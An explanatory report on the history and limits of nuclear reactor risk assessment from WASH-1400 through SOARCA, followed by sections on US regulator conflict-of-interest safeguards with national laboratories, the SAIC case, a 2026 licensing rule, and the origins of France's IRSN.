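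A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts with an event that disturbs the plant, such as a broken pipe or a failure of the grid. An event tree traces what could happen next. At each step a safety system works or fails, so the path splits, and every path ends with either a safe plant or a damaged core. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system to its possible causes, such as a faulty switch or a valve left closed after maintenance. Fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree.

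Take an invented plant that loses its grid connection 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. Two diesel generators should then start, and either one can run the cooling pumps. Each diesel fails with probability 0.03. If both fail, the staff have some hours to restore power, and the probability that they don't manage it in time is 0.2. The core then melts. If the diesels fail independently, the frequency of this path is:

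0.05 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.000009 per year

That is about 0.9 melts per 100,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

But one mechanic may have serviced both diesels and made the same mistake twice. Suppose that 5% of diesel failures have a cause that disables both machines. The probability of losing both this way is 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.0015. The remaining failures, 0.0285 for each diesel, are still independent and add 0.0285 × 0.0285, or about 0.0008. The total is 0.0023, and the frequency becomes:

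0.05 × 0.0023 × 0.2 = 0.000023 per year

One assumption that is hard to measure has raised the estimated melt frequency to about 2.3 per 100,000 reactor-years. Extra equipment also helps less than it seems to. A third diesel would make a melt 33 times rarer if the diesels failed independently, but if the shared cause disables all three, it lowers the frequency only to about 1.5 per 100,000 reactor-years.

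Analysts calculate the risk by multiplying the frequency of each path by its consequence and adding up the results. Suppose the containment holds in nine melts out of ten and one person later dies in each of those nine, but in the tenth it fails and 1,000 people die. The risk is then 0.000023 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000), or about 0.0023 deaths a year, nearly all of it from the melts in which containment fails. Specialists call the analysis up to core damage Level 1, the analysis of the radioactive release Level 2, and the analysis of harm to people and land Level 3.

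### Why the Atomic Energy Commission wanted numbers

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for Congress that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, could only reply that such an accident was very unlikely. An update in the 1960s raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown. The AEC withheld the update until 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue. Wellock (2021), the NRC's own historian, gives this account in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

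The reactor vendors' probability estimates were not useful. General Electric estimated the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine upset at less than one in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff thought a shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 demands. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called the company's figure "nonsense", and consultants to the agency's outside safety committee urged it to learn to do such analysis itself.

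In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The AEC then hired Rasmussen to direct a study of the likelihood and consequences of accidents. He warned of "a significant lack of precision" in the result.

### WASH-1400, the first full study

The AEC commissioned the work, and the NRC took it over in January 1975 and published the final report that October. The report is usually called WASH-1400, after its official number. Saul Levine of the AEC ran the project from day to day. According to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the project lasted three years, involved 60 people and cost about $4 million. About ten of the 60 were AEC employees. The laboratories and firms below supplied most of the others or worked under contract.

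| Organisation | Work for WASH-1400 |
|---|---|
| Sandia | Failure data, fault trees, consequences |
| Lawrence Livermore | Fault trees, weather modelling |
| Oak Ridge | Systems engineering, release of radioactivity, reasons behind safety designs |
| Brookhaven; Oak Ridge Associated Universities | Health effects |
| Hanford Engineering Development Laboratory | Consequences |
| Battelle's Columbus and Pacific Northwest laboratories | Release of radioactivity; Columbus also studied molten fuel |
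| Aerojet Nuclear | Failure data, fault and event trees, release of radioactivity |
| Boeing | Fault trees |
| Science Applications | Failure data, fault and event trees |
| Franklin Institute Research Laboratories | Adequacy of plant designs |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Non-nuclear risks |
| Teknekron | Technical editing |

MIT, the Stanford Research Institute, the Institute of System Sciences and the federal weather agency had small consulting contracts.

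The team analysed one pressurised water reactor, Surry in Virginia, and one boiling water reactor, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and used them to represent the 100 plants it expected to be running by about 1980. It calculated health effects for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years. This shocked AEC officials, who had thought of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event. Unexpectedly, small leaks, routine upsets and human error contributed more to the likelihood of a melt than the sudden break of a large pipe, which designers and regulators had concentrated on. But the team thought that a typical melt would kill nobody. It estimated that an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths would happen once in 100 million reactor-years, and its worst case was 3,300 early deaths.

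The executive summary compared these figures with other dangers. In its charts, 100 nuclear plants were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was. The axis was labelled "Fatalities", but the nuclear curve counted only deaths soon after the accident, as a footnote to the text explained. This left out most of the harm. For a one-in-a-million accident, the study expected fewer than ten early deaths, while the summary's table gave 170 extra cancer deaths a year, or about 5,000 if that rate lasted for 30 years.

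### The Lewis review

The draft drew about 90 comment letters, and the argument continued after the final version came out. In March 1977 Representative Morris Udall held hearings and asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead asked seven experts for a technical review (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, which included earlier critics and defenders of the study.

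Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it much more. But they could not tell whether the estimated frequency of a core melt was too high or too low. They were sure only that the margins of error were too narrow (Rasmussen's team had put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of five either way). Data were scarce, some of the statistics were wrong, and the treatment of common-cause failures was inadequate. The reviewers also doubted that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Other weaknesses made the risk look too high. For example, the event trees made little allowance for operators improvising, although operators had done so successfully during the Browns Ferry fire.

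Lewis agreed with an interviewer on the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, went further and doubted that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had established.

Lewis and colleagues were harsher about how the report was presented and checked. They thought the executive summary described the report poorly and played down the uncertainty. The report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and specialists who tried to trace a calculation through it often gave up. Much of the country's expertise for such a review was in the reactor industry, "where there were surely some inhibitions". The group complained that the study's staff had sidestepped some good criticisms, but also that many of the comments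 contained neither evidence nor analysis.

The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary in January 1979. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the commissioners also said they did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Wellock reports in *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA* that one NRC official later recalled a "chilling effect" on the staff.

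The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, defended the Reactor Safety Study's risk estimates. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* says the estimates are too low by less than a factor of four, if they are too low at all, and are more likely too high. EPRI had an interest in that conclusion, but it agreed with the Lewis group on most other points.

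### Three Mile Island

Two months after the NRC's retreat, a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Water escaped, and the operators misread the situation and turned off pumps that the core needed. Part of the fuel melted.

The Three Mile Island accident was a small leak made worse by human error, a kind of accident that WASH-1400 had ranked as a larger share of the risk than previously thought. Six months earlier, the Lewis group had complained that the NRC's research and regulation still did not give such accidents enough weight. WASH-1400 had not predicted the exact sequence, in which operators switched off working pumps, and the plant it used to represent pressurised water reactors came from a different vendor. It had correctly predicted that the containment would hold most of the radioactivity after such an accident.

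Official inquiries then called for more risk assessment. The NRC paid Sandia to study fires and human error, and Livermore to study earthquakes. The Lewis group had named all three as weak spots. WASH-1400 had identified station blackout, the failure of all alternating-current power, as important in 1975, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

### Sandia's siting study of 1982

The NRC commissioned Sandia to help it decide how far from towns companies should build future reactors. Sandia defined five standard releases of radioactivity and calculated what each would do at 91 sites, regardless of the plant's design. It did not estimate how often accidents would happen.

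In the worst of the five cases, the core suffers severe damage, and all safety systems and the containment fail after an hour and a half. The calculated toll was 92 early deaths at Peach Bottom and 45 at Surry. With 50 people per square mile around the plant, typical results were 47 to 140 early deaths and 730 to 860 later deaths from cancer. In the next case, the containment systems still remove some of the radioactivity before it leaks out, and the results were no early deaths and 95 to 140 deaths from cancer.

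Much of the public dispute was about the worst case. A House subcommittee released worst-case results for US plants in November 1982, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group critical of the industry's safety record, still cited them years later. The figures assume that a worst-case release has happened. They cannot refute a low estimate of risk, because risk also depends on how often such a release occurs.

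### NUREG-1150, five plants in 1990

The NRC's research office commissioned NUREG-1150, the successor to WASH-1400. It covered Surry and Peach Bottom again and added Zion, Sequoyah and Grand Gulf. Sandia directed the core damage analysis for all the plants except Zion, according to the laboratory's paper *Evolution of PRA methodology and insights since WASH-1400*.

The new study tried to fix how uncertainty was treated. Where data were missing, the team asked panels of specialists for estimates and carried the range of their answers through to the results. The commissioners asked for a peer review of the 1989 draft because the NRC planned to base its policy on severe accidents partly on the findings.

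The table gives core damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. WASH-1400 had one rounded figure for both plants.

| Estimate | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400 | 5 | 5 |
| NUREG-1150, internal causes, including station blackout | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| Station blackout alone | 2.7 | 0.22 |
| NUREG-1150, fires and earthquakes | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| NUREG-1150, total | 6.6 | 2.8 |

For internal causes, the results support Bartel's view that plants were safer than WASH-1400 had found, by a wide margin at Peach Bottom. But fires and earthquakes raise Peach Bottom's figure sixfold and take Surry's above WASH-1400's 1975 estimate, so the Lewis group had been right to doubt that these hazards were negligible. Station blackout, the accident in the invented example, made up two-thirds of Surry's total from internal causes.

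### SOARCA

After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the NRC reassessed the effects of a severe accident and concluded that some of its earlier studies were too pessimistic to be useful. It then started the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), with Sandia as its main contractor. The owners of the Surry and Peach Bottom nuclear plants supplied data and helped work out how quickly operators could act.

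SOARCA studied only selected accidents, so it is not a full PRA. It chose accidents that earlier assessments expected at least once in a million reactor-years, or at least once in 10 million if the radioactivity would escape the containment early. It added one rarer accident at Surry because NUREG-1150 had found it important. SOARCA used Sandia's codes to model each accident from the reactor to the effects on the public, once with the emergency equipment that the NRC had required since 2001 and once without.

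The modelled accidents unfolded slowly. In the most likely one, a long station blackout without the extra equipment, radioactivity escaped after about 20 hours at Peach Bottom and 45 hours at Surry. Most of the accidents released 0.5 to 2% of the core's iodine and caesium, compared with 45% of the iodine and 67% of the caesium in Sandia's worst case of 1982. The NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* (2012) puts the risk of early death at essentially zero. If the long blackout happened at Peach Bottom, someone living within 10 miles would have about one chance in 11,000 of dying from a cancer it caused. Multiplying that by the accident's frequency gives a risk of roughly 3 in 10 billion per year.

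The report urges caution about any risk below one in 10 million, because accidents outside the study could matter more. Its comparison with the NRC's safety goal, which is thousands of times higher, is incomplete for the same reason. The advantage over the 1982 results also shrinks when the area extends to 50 miles.

The NRC and Sandia later tested how much the results depended on uncertain inputs. Leggett (2020), in *Benefits and Uses of the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Project*, reports that they varied the key inputs for one blackout at each of three plants, Peach Bottom, Surry and Sequoyah (whose containment uses ice to condense steam). All three analyses supported the earlier conclusions. Because each analysis started from a single accident, they could not show whether the analysts had chosen the right accidents to study.

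A full answer needs a Level 3 PRA, which follows many accident paths through to harm outside the plant. The NRC has a project to do one for a site. In December 2012 the commissioners asked for the extra SOARCA work to support that project, which Leggett still described as ongoing in 2020.

### Did the sponsors shape the results?

There is strong evidence that the AEC's commissioners influenced the scope and presentation of WASH-1400. The study was independent on paper: Rasmussen answered directly to the commissioners, and the report states that they gave no direction beyond the original charter. But Wellock, who had access to a notebook that an AEC staff member kept at the time, writes that Commissioner James Ramey "micromanaged numerous aspects of the study", resisted any estimate of consequences until the probabilities looked reassuring, and added the comparison with everyday risks. In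 January 1973 Ramey said, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it".

Ramey relented that May, when Rasmussen presented a rough estimate that a core melt with serious health effects was a one-in-a-million event. In September, long before the study was complete, Rasmussen told Congress it would probably be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. By then the AEC was already citing the study in its environmental reviews.

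It is much harder to show that the sponsors distorted the calculations. The 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, the opposite of what the AEC wanted. The Lewis group, which included critics, found some errors that overstated the risk and others that understated it. Robert Budnitz, who served on the group and later ran the NRC's research office, has since said that the study team did everything it could to be realistic.

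The UCS says risk assessments wrongly assume that ageing is harmless, that reactor vessels cannot break, and that workers make fewer mistakes than they do in practice. WASH-1400 partly answers the objection about vessels, because it estimated the chance of a rupture and found it too small to matter. But the UCS points to the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts, which closed because its vessel had become brittle. The Lewis group agreed that data on human error were weak.

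There is also some evidence that results depend on who calculates them. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, an article for the UCS, Lochbaum (2017) compared the industry's and the NRC's risk estimates for ten serious safety violations since 2000. The industry's estimates averaged about an eighth of the NRC's and never exceeded half. The gap had been similar for events in the 1970s. Lochbaum selected cases that the NRC had rated as serious, which favours high NRC estimates, so the typical gap may be smaller. Still, a regulator that relied on the operators' models would have had much lower estimates in all ten cases. Lochbaum also quotes a May 1975 memo in which Hanauer, who had recruited Rasmussen three years earlier, wrote, "You can make probabilistic numbers prove anything".

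SOARCA raises a milder version of the same concern. Its sponsor set out to correct studies it already considered too pessimistic, and one of its stated aims was to communicate better with the public. Seven of the 11 outside reviewers came from engineering or consulting firms and one from EPRI. The others included an expert from France's IRSN, and none came from a group critical of nuclear power. The NRC did take public comments on the draft, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the study. SOARCA's published models also let other researchers check and reuse the work, which readers of WASH-1400 had struggled to do.

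### What the accidents can and cannot show

In 1978 the Lewis group counted some 300 reactor-years of experience with large commercial reactors. If WASH-1400 was right, the chance of at least one core melt over those reactor-years was about 1.5%, or 7% at the top of the study's range. Three Mile Island was therefore either bad luck or a sign that the estimate was too low.

A single accident cannot settle which. If melts occur at random at a steady rate, one melt in 300 reactor-years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 54 to one in 12,000 (a 95% interval). WASH-1400's figure falls just outside that range. But ending the count right after an accident exaggerates the rate. Roughly 100 American reactors have since run for about four decades without another melt. One melt in 4,000 reactor-years is consistent with any rate between one in 700 and one in 160,000. That range includes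 every total in the table above, as well as rates 20 times worse. The plants also changed after the accident, so the longer record mixes reactors with different risks.

Fukushima tests the assumptions behind these studies, although it cannot directly test the estimates for Surry or Peach Bottom, which do not face the same tsunamis. It is also awkward to count, because one tsunami led to three core melts. Like bad servicing that disables two diesel generators, the tsunami was a common cause of failure, but on a larger scale. It struck several reactors at once, whereas SOARCA modelled accidents at one reactor at a time. SOARCA also cut off releases after 48 hours on the grounds that help would have arrived by then, but the releases at Fukushima went on for longer. The study was almost finished when the accident happened, and the NRC added an appendix that discusses both problems.

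Neither accident killed anyone through acute radiation sickness, which fits the prediction that most core melts cause few or no early deaths. Operating experience can't test the estimates for the worst accidents, because they are predicted to be so rare. WASH-1400 estimated that an accident with 1,000 early deaths would happen once in 100 million reactor-years, or once in a million years for a fleet of 100 reactors.

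## How does the US regulator guard against conflicts of interest at the laboratories?

Idaho National Laboratory maintains the NRC's risk software, but it also works for the DOE on new kinds of reactor and helps the companies that hope to sell them. Other laboratories have a similar mix of clients. A laboratory that has spent years on a reactor's fuel knows more about that fuel than almost anyone else the NRC could hire, but it also has reasons to want the fuel to succeed.

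An organisational conflict of interest arises when an expert body's other work or clients could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. It can exist even if every engineer involved is honest. A laboratory may hope for more work from a developer, or it may have to criticise a design its own staff helped draw up. It could also gain an unfair advantage by reading one company's confidential documents for the NRC and then advising a competitor.

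### From disclosure to waiver

Congress addressed these conflicts in 1978 by adding section 170A to the Atomic Energy Act. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Conflicts of interest relating to contracts and other arrangements*, requires anyone seeking a research or technical contract with the NRC to first disclose all relevant information about a possible conflict.

The NRC may then sign the contract if a conflict is unlikely or if conditions in the contract would avoid it. If the conflict is unavoidable, the NRC may sign only if this is in the national interest and the contract limits the possible harm. In 2005 Congress relaxed this last condition for the DOE's laboratories. According to the *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories*, the NRC may in extraordinary circumstances use a laboratory even if it cannot limit the harm from a conflict,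 provided it records an adequate justification.

NRC regulations list typical conflicts of interest. *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (Tatel, 2010), a federal appeal court ruling, quotes several of them. One is advising the NRC in a technical area while consulting in the same area for a company the NRC regulates. Another is helping such a company with the same or a similar matter. A general clause covers any other role that might bias a contractor's judgement.

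Suppose the NRC wants a laboratory to check how a developer predicts corrosion in a molten salt reactor, but a team there is already running corrosion tests for the developer. The NRC could avoid the conflict by hiring a different laboratory. If no other laboratory has the skills, it could require staff who have never worked for the developer and forbid them to share documents with the test team. But both teams would still answer to the same director, who may value the developer's business.

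As a last resort, the NRC can waive its conflict-of-interest rules. Under Management Directive 11.7, which the NRC (2017) revised in July of that year, the head of the office that wants the work reviews and signs the waiver request. The agency's lawyers and its competition advocate, an official who promotes open bidding, must agree. The director of administration then submits the request to the executive director for operations, the most senior official below the commissioners, who approves or rejects it. Everyone who decides on a waiver therefore works for the agency that needs the laboratory's help. The NRC's Inspector General investigates reported violations and periodically audits the agreements.

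### The SAIC case

The NRC cannot avoid, mitigate or waive a conflict of interest that it doesn't know about. For example, it didn't know about a conflict at Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a private contractor that had worked on the Reactor Safety Study under an earlier name. Section 170A applies to private contractors like SAIC as well as to national laboratories.

In 1992 the NRC hired SAIC to support a possible rule on slightly radioactive material from nuclear sites. The rule could have let companies release or recycle such material without individual restrictions. SAIC reviewed the scientific literature and estimated the radiation doses that recycled material would cause. The NRC published its paper on the options in 1999 and gave SAIC a second contract to continue the work.

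Both contracts required SAIC to get written approval before taking on work that might create a conflict, and to immediately disclose any conflict it discovered. SAIC certified that it had none, and repeated the certification each time the two sides modified the first contract.

The DOE hired British Nuclear Fuels in 1997 to clean up buildings at its Oak Ridge site, and British Nuclear Fuels hired SAIC as a subcontractor. In 1999 SAIC also worked for Bechtel Jacobs, another contractor at the site, helping to estimate radiation doses from contaminated scrap metal and comparing the costs and benefits of recycling it.

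The NRC learned of this at an open meeting in October 1999, when a member of the public alleged that SAIC had conflicting projects. The agency asked SAIC about its other recycling work, concluded that the company had taken on potentially conflicting roles without proper disclosure, and ordered it to stop. The two sides then ended the second contract at no cost to either.

The government sued SAIC in 2004 for breach of contract and under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that knowingly submit false bills to the government. A jury found against SAIC on both counts in 2008. It awarded $78 for the breach. The rest of the judgment, about $6.5 million in total, came under the False Claims Act, which triples damages and adds penalties.

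In December 2010 the appeal court upheld the finding of breach. Tatel wrote that the evidence allowed the jury to conclude that SAIC had failed to avoid potential conflicts and to disclose them. But the court threw out the False Claims Act verdict and ordered a new trial on those claims. The trial judge had wrongly told jurors that they could pool what all of SAIC's employees knew, so they could have found that the company knowingly deceived the regulator even if no one there understood the whole situation. The judge had also wrongly told them to ignore the value of SAIC's work when calculating damages.

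SAIC, by then renamed Leidos, agreed in 2014 to pay $1.5 million to settle the case. The Justice Department's *Science Applications International Corporation Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million* states that the False Claims Act charges remain allegations.

The courts decided that SAIC broke its 1992 contract, but they did not find that it knowingly deceived the NRC. SAIC said it had reasonably believed there was no conflict, because the NRC does not regulate work at DOE sites. The government replied that the metal would come under NRC rules once it left the site. The appeal court thought the evidence could support either side's account of what SAIC knew. The government also alleged that an SAIC employee had pasted material from a report for the NRC into one for Bechtel Jacobs. No court found that SAIC's advice was technically wrong, and the company said NRC officials had praised it. The NRC abandoned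 the proposed rule in 2005.

### The 2010 audit

A decade after the SAIC affair came to light, the NRC's Inspector General examined how the agency handled conflicts of interest at the DOE's laboratories. The agency had 186 agreements with the laboratories, worth about $365 million, and the auditors reviewed a random sample of 37 files. Thirty-five addressed conflicts of interest. In one of the other two, the laboratory had not answered the question about conflicts, and the other was missing the laboratory's proposal.

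Six files recorded a potential conflict, and three of those contained a waiver. The auditors found that NRC managers had taken the right steps in all six. If the sample was typical, about 30 of the 186 agreements involved a potential conflict and about 15 had a waiver, though with so few files the true numbers could easily be half or double these estimates.

The audit concluded that the NRC was complying with section 170A. But it tested whether staff had dealt with the conflicts they knew about, so a laboratory that left a client out of its disclosure could have passed. SAIC might have passed the same test in 1998, when it had certified that it had no conflicts. The auditors interviewed NRC staff, the DOE's own auditors and executives of a private research organisation, but their description of their methods mentions no interviews at the laboratories. They did not test whether the agreed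 precautions worked, or whether laboratories with a conflict gave more lenient advice.

The auditors were more critical of how the NRC chose its suppliers. They read 38 written justifications for using a laboratory, judged 20 of them weak or inadequate, and found no sign in 32 that anyone had considered a private firm. For example, the justification for a metallurgical examination of a radioactive piece of a reactor vessel head cited the laboratory's shielded workshop, but other organisations had such facilities too. The auditors also showed the executives 18 kinds of work that the NRC had awarded because of the laboratories' "unique abilities". The executives thought their organisation could do 12 of them, although the auditors noted that this did not prove it could.

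These weaknesses matter for conflicts of interest as well as for cost. A conflict-of-interest waiver is easiest to defend when nobody else can do the work, and the NRC cannot know that unless it has looked for alternatives. Small projects also got the least scrutiny, as agreements worth up to $1 million, nearly 80% of the total, went ahead without review by anyone outside the office that wanted the work.

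The auditors recommended market research and an outside review of every justification. The 2017 directive makes office directors responsible for adequate market research, and the contracts division must agree that a laboratory is an appropriate choice.

### Could the NRC go elsewhere?

NRC staff had already looked for alternatives to the laboratories in 1998. The NRC and the DOE had started a pilot project in which the NRC would regulate some of the DOE's facilities. If the project expanded, the laboratories would be advising the NRC about their owner, the DOE. The laboratories were also taking on more commercial work.

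SECY-99-043, a paper for the commissioners titled *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (Travers, 1999), reports that NRC staff identified 28 technical areas in which wider regulation of the DOE could create conflicts. The staff advertised for other suppliers, and 72 firms and universities replied. NRC specialists then judged whether each could do the work and whether it might have a conflict of its own.

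| Suppliers outside the DOE's laboratories | Technical areas |
|---|---|
| None able to do the work | 4 |
| Some able, but all of these had a potential conflict | 7 |
| Some able, and potential conflicts affected only part of the field | 16 |
| Some able, and no potential conflicts found | 1 |

The four areas without another supplier were digital control systems, fire protection, radiation damage and fuel behaviour. The staff also found nobody else who could test highly irradiated metal for cracking. That left 17 of the 28 areas in which the NRC could hope to hire someone capable and free of potential conflicts.

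In criticality safety, for example, every firm that replied could do the work, but each had a significant potential conflict of interest because it had long worked at DOE nuclear sites. Replacing a laboratory with one of these firms would hardly have made the advice more independent of the DOE.

The staff concluded that the existing procedures would be enough, but that the NRC might need far more waivers. If the same conflict kept recurring, the executive director could approve a waiver for a whole class of work. The NRC could also ask Congress to change the law.

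The survey was rough because it relied on suppliers' descriptions of themselves and left out any that did not reply. A potential conflict can also prove avoidable on closer inspection. The survey is now more than 27 years old. Congress never gave the NRC general authority over the DOE's sites, so most of the conflicts the staff prepared for did not arise.

SECY-99-043 also took a narrow view of conflicts of interest. It said that wider regulation of the DOE would not affect work such as reviews of commercial licence applications, because the applicant is a power company. It did not treat the DOE's task of promoting nuclear power as a conflict in itself, although it could count as one under the IAEA's GSG-12.

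### A separate centre for nuclear waste

The DOE had a direct stake in the NRC's decision in one field, the disposal of spent fuel. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the DOE responsible for building an underground repository for the fuel and required it to get a licence from the NRC. The DOE's laboratories studied the proposed site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada and helped to prepare the application. If the NRC had hired them to review it, they would have been checking their own work or that of close colleagues.

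In 1987 the NRC set up the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses (CNWRA) at the Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in San Antonio, Texas, to provide a long-term source of geologists, chemists and engineers who did not depend on the DOE. Waiving the conflict for each contract would have been a poor solution, because it would have affected almost every question about the repository for decades. The centre supported the NRC's review after the DOE applied for a licence to build the repository in 2008.

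The centre could also take over work on related subjects. Travers describes how the NRC moved a spent fuel review to the CNWRA because the laboratory it first considered had a significant conflict. In 1999 the staff thought the centre could take on more work in at least two of the 28 areas, but its charter limited what the NRC could give it.

The arrangement suited nuclear waste because the subject was well defined and the work would last many years. It would be harder to justify for skills that the NRC seldom needs. A centre created for one regulator also depends heavily on that regulator for its income, so its independence from the DOE comes with a closer tie to the NRC.

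### Laboratory work for reactor developers

Laboratories now help private developers as a matter of government policy. In 2015 the DOE launched the Gateway for Accelerated Innovation in Nuclear (GAIN), which gives companies access to the laboratories' experts, computer codes and test equipment. If a company wins a GAIN voucher for a proposed project, the DOE pays the laboratory to do most of the work. The company gets no cash and must cover at least a fifth of the cost, which it can do with its staff's time.

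The vouchers are useful for safety because they let a small company have its fuel or materials tested by experts. The NRC also benefits when applications contain better data. But each voucher gives a laboratory a client whose reactor the NRC may later ask it to assess. In a small field like molten salt chemistry, several vouchers could involve most of the experts the NRC would want to hire.

Reactor demonstrations involve the laboratories more deeply. The DOE can authorise a reactor under its own control without an NRC licence. *DOE-STD-1271-2025* (2025), a departmental standard, quotes President Trump's instruction to the DOE in Executive Order 14301 of May 2025 to "significantly expedite the review, approval, and deployment of advanced reactors". The order also covers the national laboratories' procedures. The armed forces are another route. Perkins Coie's *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing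 Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the US Army and Air Force have invited proposals for very small reactors.

A laboratory's staff may test a reactor's fuel for the developer and also help the DOE authorise the first unit. When the developer applies for a commercial licence, the NRC may want to consult the same people.

### The October 2026 rule on test data

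On 22 October 2026 the NRC completed a rule on how companies can use the results of such demonstrations. It was the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under Executive Order 14300. Section 5(d) of the order called for a faster route for designs that the DOE or the military had already tested. Under the order, the NRC should look only at risks that arise from the new commercial use and not revisit risks that the other departments have dealt with.

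The NRC already required developers of novel reactors to show that their safety features work, either through analysis, test programmes and experience or by testing a prototype. Under the new rule, they can also refer to a DOE or military authorisation. An applicant that does this must identify how parts of the earlier authorisation satisfy NRC regulations, and explain how any changes in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions meet those regulations.

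For example, a company might run a small reactor at a remote DOE site and show that the reactor cools itself after a shutdown. If the company then wanted to build a larger version near a town, it could cite the test, but it would still have to show that the cooling works at the larger size, that the plant could withstand local earthquakes and floods, and that the risk to the larger number of people nearby was acceptable.

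The NRC received 136 separate comment submissions on its draft, according to its announcement, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Supporters, who called the traditional route slow and expensive, included the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission. The DOE had chosen both companies for a reactor pilot programme in 2025, so they stood to gain from the rule.

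The critics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies in Oregon and New York. According to Wilkinson, the critics' main objections were that some of the data could be classified and so closed to civilian scrutiny, and that the DOE and the military may accept risks, or rely on forms of containment, that the NRC would not allow at a commercial plant. Other commenters feared that the rule would lower safety standards. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) notes that critics had already accused the administration of reducing the NRC's independence when it set an 18-month deadline for reviews.

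The NRC replied that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review" and that applicants must still meet all its requirements. In the draft rule, the NRC (2026) had listed an earlier authorisation, together with successful testing, as a third option alongside the two existing ones, which could suggest that they replaced the usual demonstration of safety. The final rule moves this option to a separate subsection and requires applicants to explain how the authorisation and testing satisfy the existing requirement.

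This answers the objection about standards better than the one about independence. An NRC reviewer can check that a DOE result applies to a new plant without checking that the result is right. In April the agency wrote that it did not expect to repeat technical reviews by the DOE or the military where they covered the same issues. That saves work, and a test of a real reactor can be stronger evidence than a calculation. But if the DOE's reviewers missed an error, the NRC might not look for it.

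The safeguards in section 170A would help little, because they apply only to experts whom the NRC itself hires. If a laboratory helps a developer and the DOE then authorises the reactor, their conclusions reach the NRC as part of the application. No NRC contract is involved, so the section's duty to disclose does not apply. The NRC's reviewers would have to ask who did the work and for whom.

How closely they check will depend partly on the NRC's guidance. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026), the agency issued the first instalment on 23 November. This voluntary guidance directs applicants to the relevant NRC requirements in selected areas.

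## How did France's separate expert institute work?

Until the end of 2024, two public bodies oversaw nuclear safety in France. The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) was the regulator and made the decisions, and the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN) supplied much of the technical assessment behind those decisions. Both bodies dealt mainly with state-owned EDF, which ran all 56 of the country's power reactors.

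### Out of the Atomic Energy Commission

France founded its atomic energy commission, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), in 1945 to research civil and military uses of the atom. At first the engineers who designed its installations also looked after their safety. In 1960 the CEA set up a safety commission to authorise installations, with four expert subcommittees to advise it. Fugit and Piednoir (2023) see this as the first distinction between experts and decision-makers in *Les conséquences d'une éventuelle réorganisation de l'ASN et de l'IRSN*, a report for the French parliament's science office. But the experts and the decision-makers both worked for the CEA, which also operated the installations. No law specified who should check EDF's first power reactors, so EDF turned to the same commission. EDF's representatives attended the meetings and left before the members deliberated.

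In 1973 the industry ministry created a safety service, which started with three engineers. The service had no experts of its own, so the CEA did the studies and presented them to a standing group of specialists, whose advice the service followed. The government considered moving the CEA's safety experts to a fully independent body, but trade unions feared this would begin the break-up of the CEA. As a compromise, the government created the Institut de protection et de sûreté nucléaire (IPSN), an expert institute that remained attached to the CEA.

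Lorino (2024), in *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France*, identifies two problems with IPSN's position within the CEA. The CEA was a nuclear operator, which created a risk of conflicts of interest, and its culture of confidentiality made it hard to publish expert opinions. The public had become less tolerant of secrecy after the authorities were not open about fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. In 1998 the parliamentarian Jean-Yves Le Déaut recommended an independent regulator and an expert agency outside the CEA. A law of 9 May 2001 provided for the agency, and the government set it up by decree in 2002 as IRSN, merging IPSN with the state's radiation protection office.

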